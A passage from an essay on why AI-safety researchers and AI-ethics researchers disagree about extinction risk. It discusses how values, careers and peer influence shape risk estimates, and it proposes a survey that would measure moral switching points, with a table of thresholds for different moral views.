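Values and beliefs probably affect each other. A researcher who spends her days with people harmed by clumsy software constantly sees AI fail, and may find it hard to imagine a system competent enough to kill everyone. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations has more reason to read about extinction, and may come to think it more likely because he has read so many descriptions of how it could happen.

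Self-interest and social pressure may also influence people's views. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. People whose careers depend on present harms being the main problem may be biased in a similar way. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative things each group could learn was whether its own peers had changed their minds. They think this is probably because people trust their peers' judgement, but it could also be because people dislike disagreeing with their friends.

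Beliefs can also shape values, or at least make it unnecessary to work them out. Someone who thinks that AI can't cause extinction has never had to decide whether 8 billion tiny claims outweigh 1,000 large ones. In the podcast study, evaluative clashes made up 16% of all disagreements about existential risk but only 11% of the root disagreements. The models' classifications suggest that many clashes over values would disappear if the speakers settled something else first.

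The finding that most disagreements are factual is less encouraging if people's values, friends or careers influence their estimates, because more evidence may then not bring those estimates closer together. Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between them. Such influence would also mean that the test at the start of this section understates the role of values, since it counts a disagreement about probabilities as factual even when values have caused it.

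### A survey that would separate them

None of these studies measured how the two sides choose when both are given the same facts. Researchers could do this with a survey based on something like the two-programme example. They would tell every respondent exactly what each programme achieves, then increase the cut in extinction risk until the respondent switched from A to B. The switching point would roughly indicate the moral view behind the choice.

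| Moral view | Cut in extinction risk at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Add up gains, including those of 100 trillion future people | 1 in 700 billion |
| Add up gains to living people | 1 in 28 million |
| The same, with extra weight for the worse off (gamma 2, judged by outcomes) | 1 in 14 million |
| The same, with ten times the weight for wrongful losses | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Add up claims only if each is large enough | Between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 35 |
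| Compare claims one pair at a time | 2 in 7 |
| Absolute duty to repair a wrong first | None |

Hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 14 million and 1 in 28 million, so the survey couldn't distinguish the finer positions near the top. It could distinguish people who add up tiny claims from those who don't, which makes by far the largest difference.

The researchers would then vary the victims while keeping the size of the losses the same. A's beneficiaries would be poor in some versions and comfortable in others. Some respondents would learn the beneficiaries' names, and some would learn that the fund itself had caused their losses. To find out how much future people matter to respondents, the researchers could have a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation after the catastrophe in one version and leave no survivors in another. A respondent whose switching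 point was the same in both would be giving no weight to whether later generations exist.

Such a survey would need to include people like Gebru and Buolamwini as well as people who work on extinction risk, because the public's answers can't show why those two groups disagree. If both groups switched at about the same point, their dispute would be about facts. The researchers could then ask each respondent to estimate the risk, and see whether this estimate or the switching point better predicted what the respondent wanted governments to fund.

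The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe the survey's premises. Someone who distrusts AI companies may read that a research programme cuts the risk by one percentage point, but assume that the money would actually help those companies build more powerful systems, and so choose A. Asking the same question about an asteroid, with identical numbers, would help detect this. A respondent who would pay to deflect the asteroid but not to control AI doesn't object to adding up small claims. She may distrust the people who would spend the money, or think that the companies that created the danger should pay to remove it.
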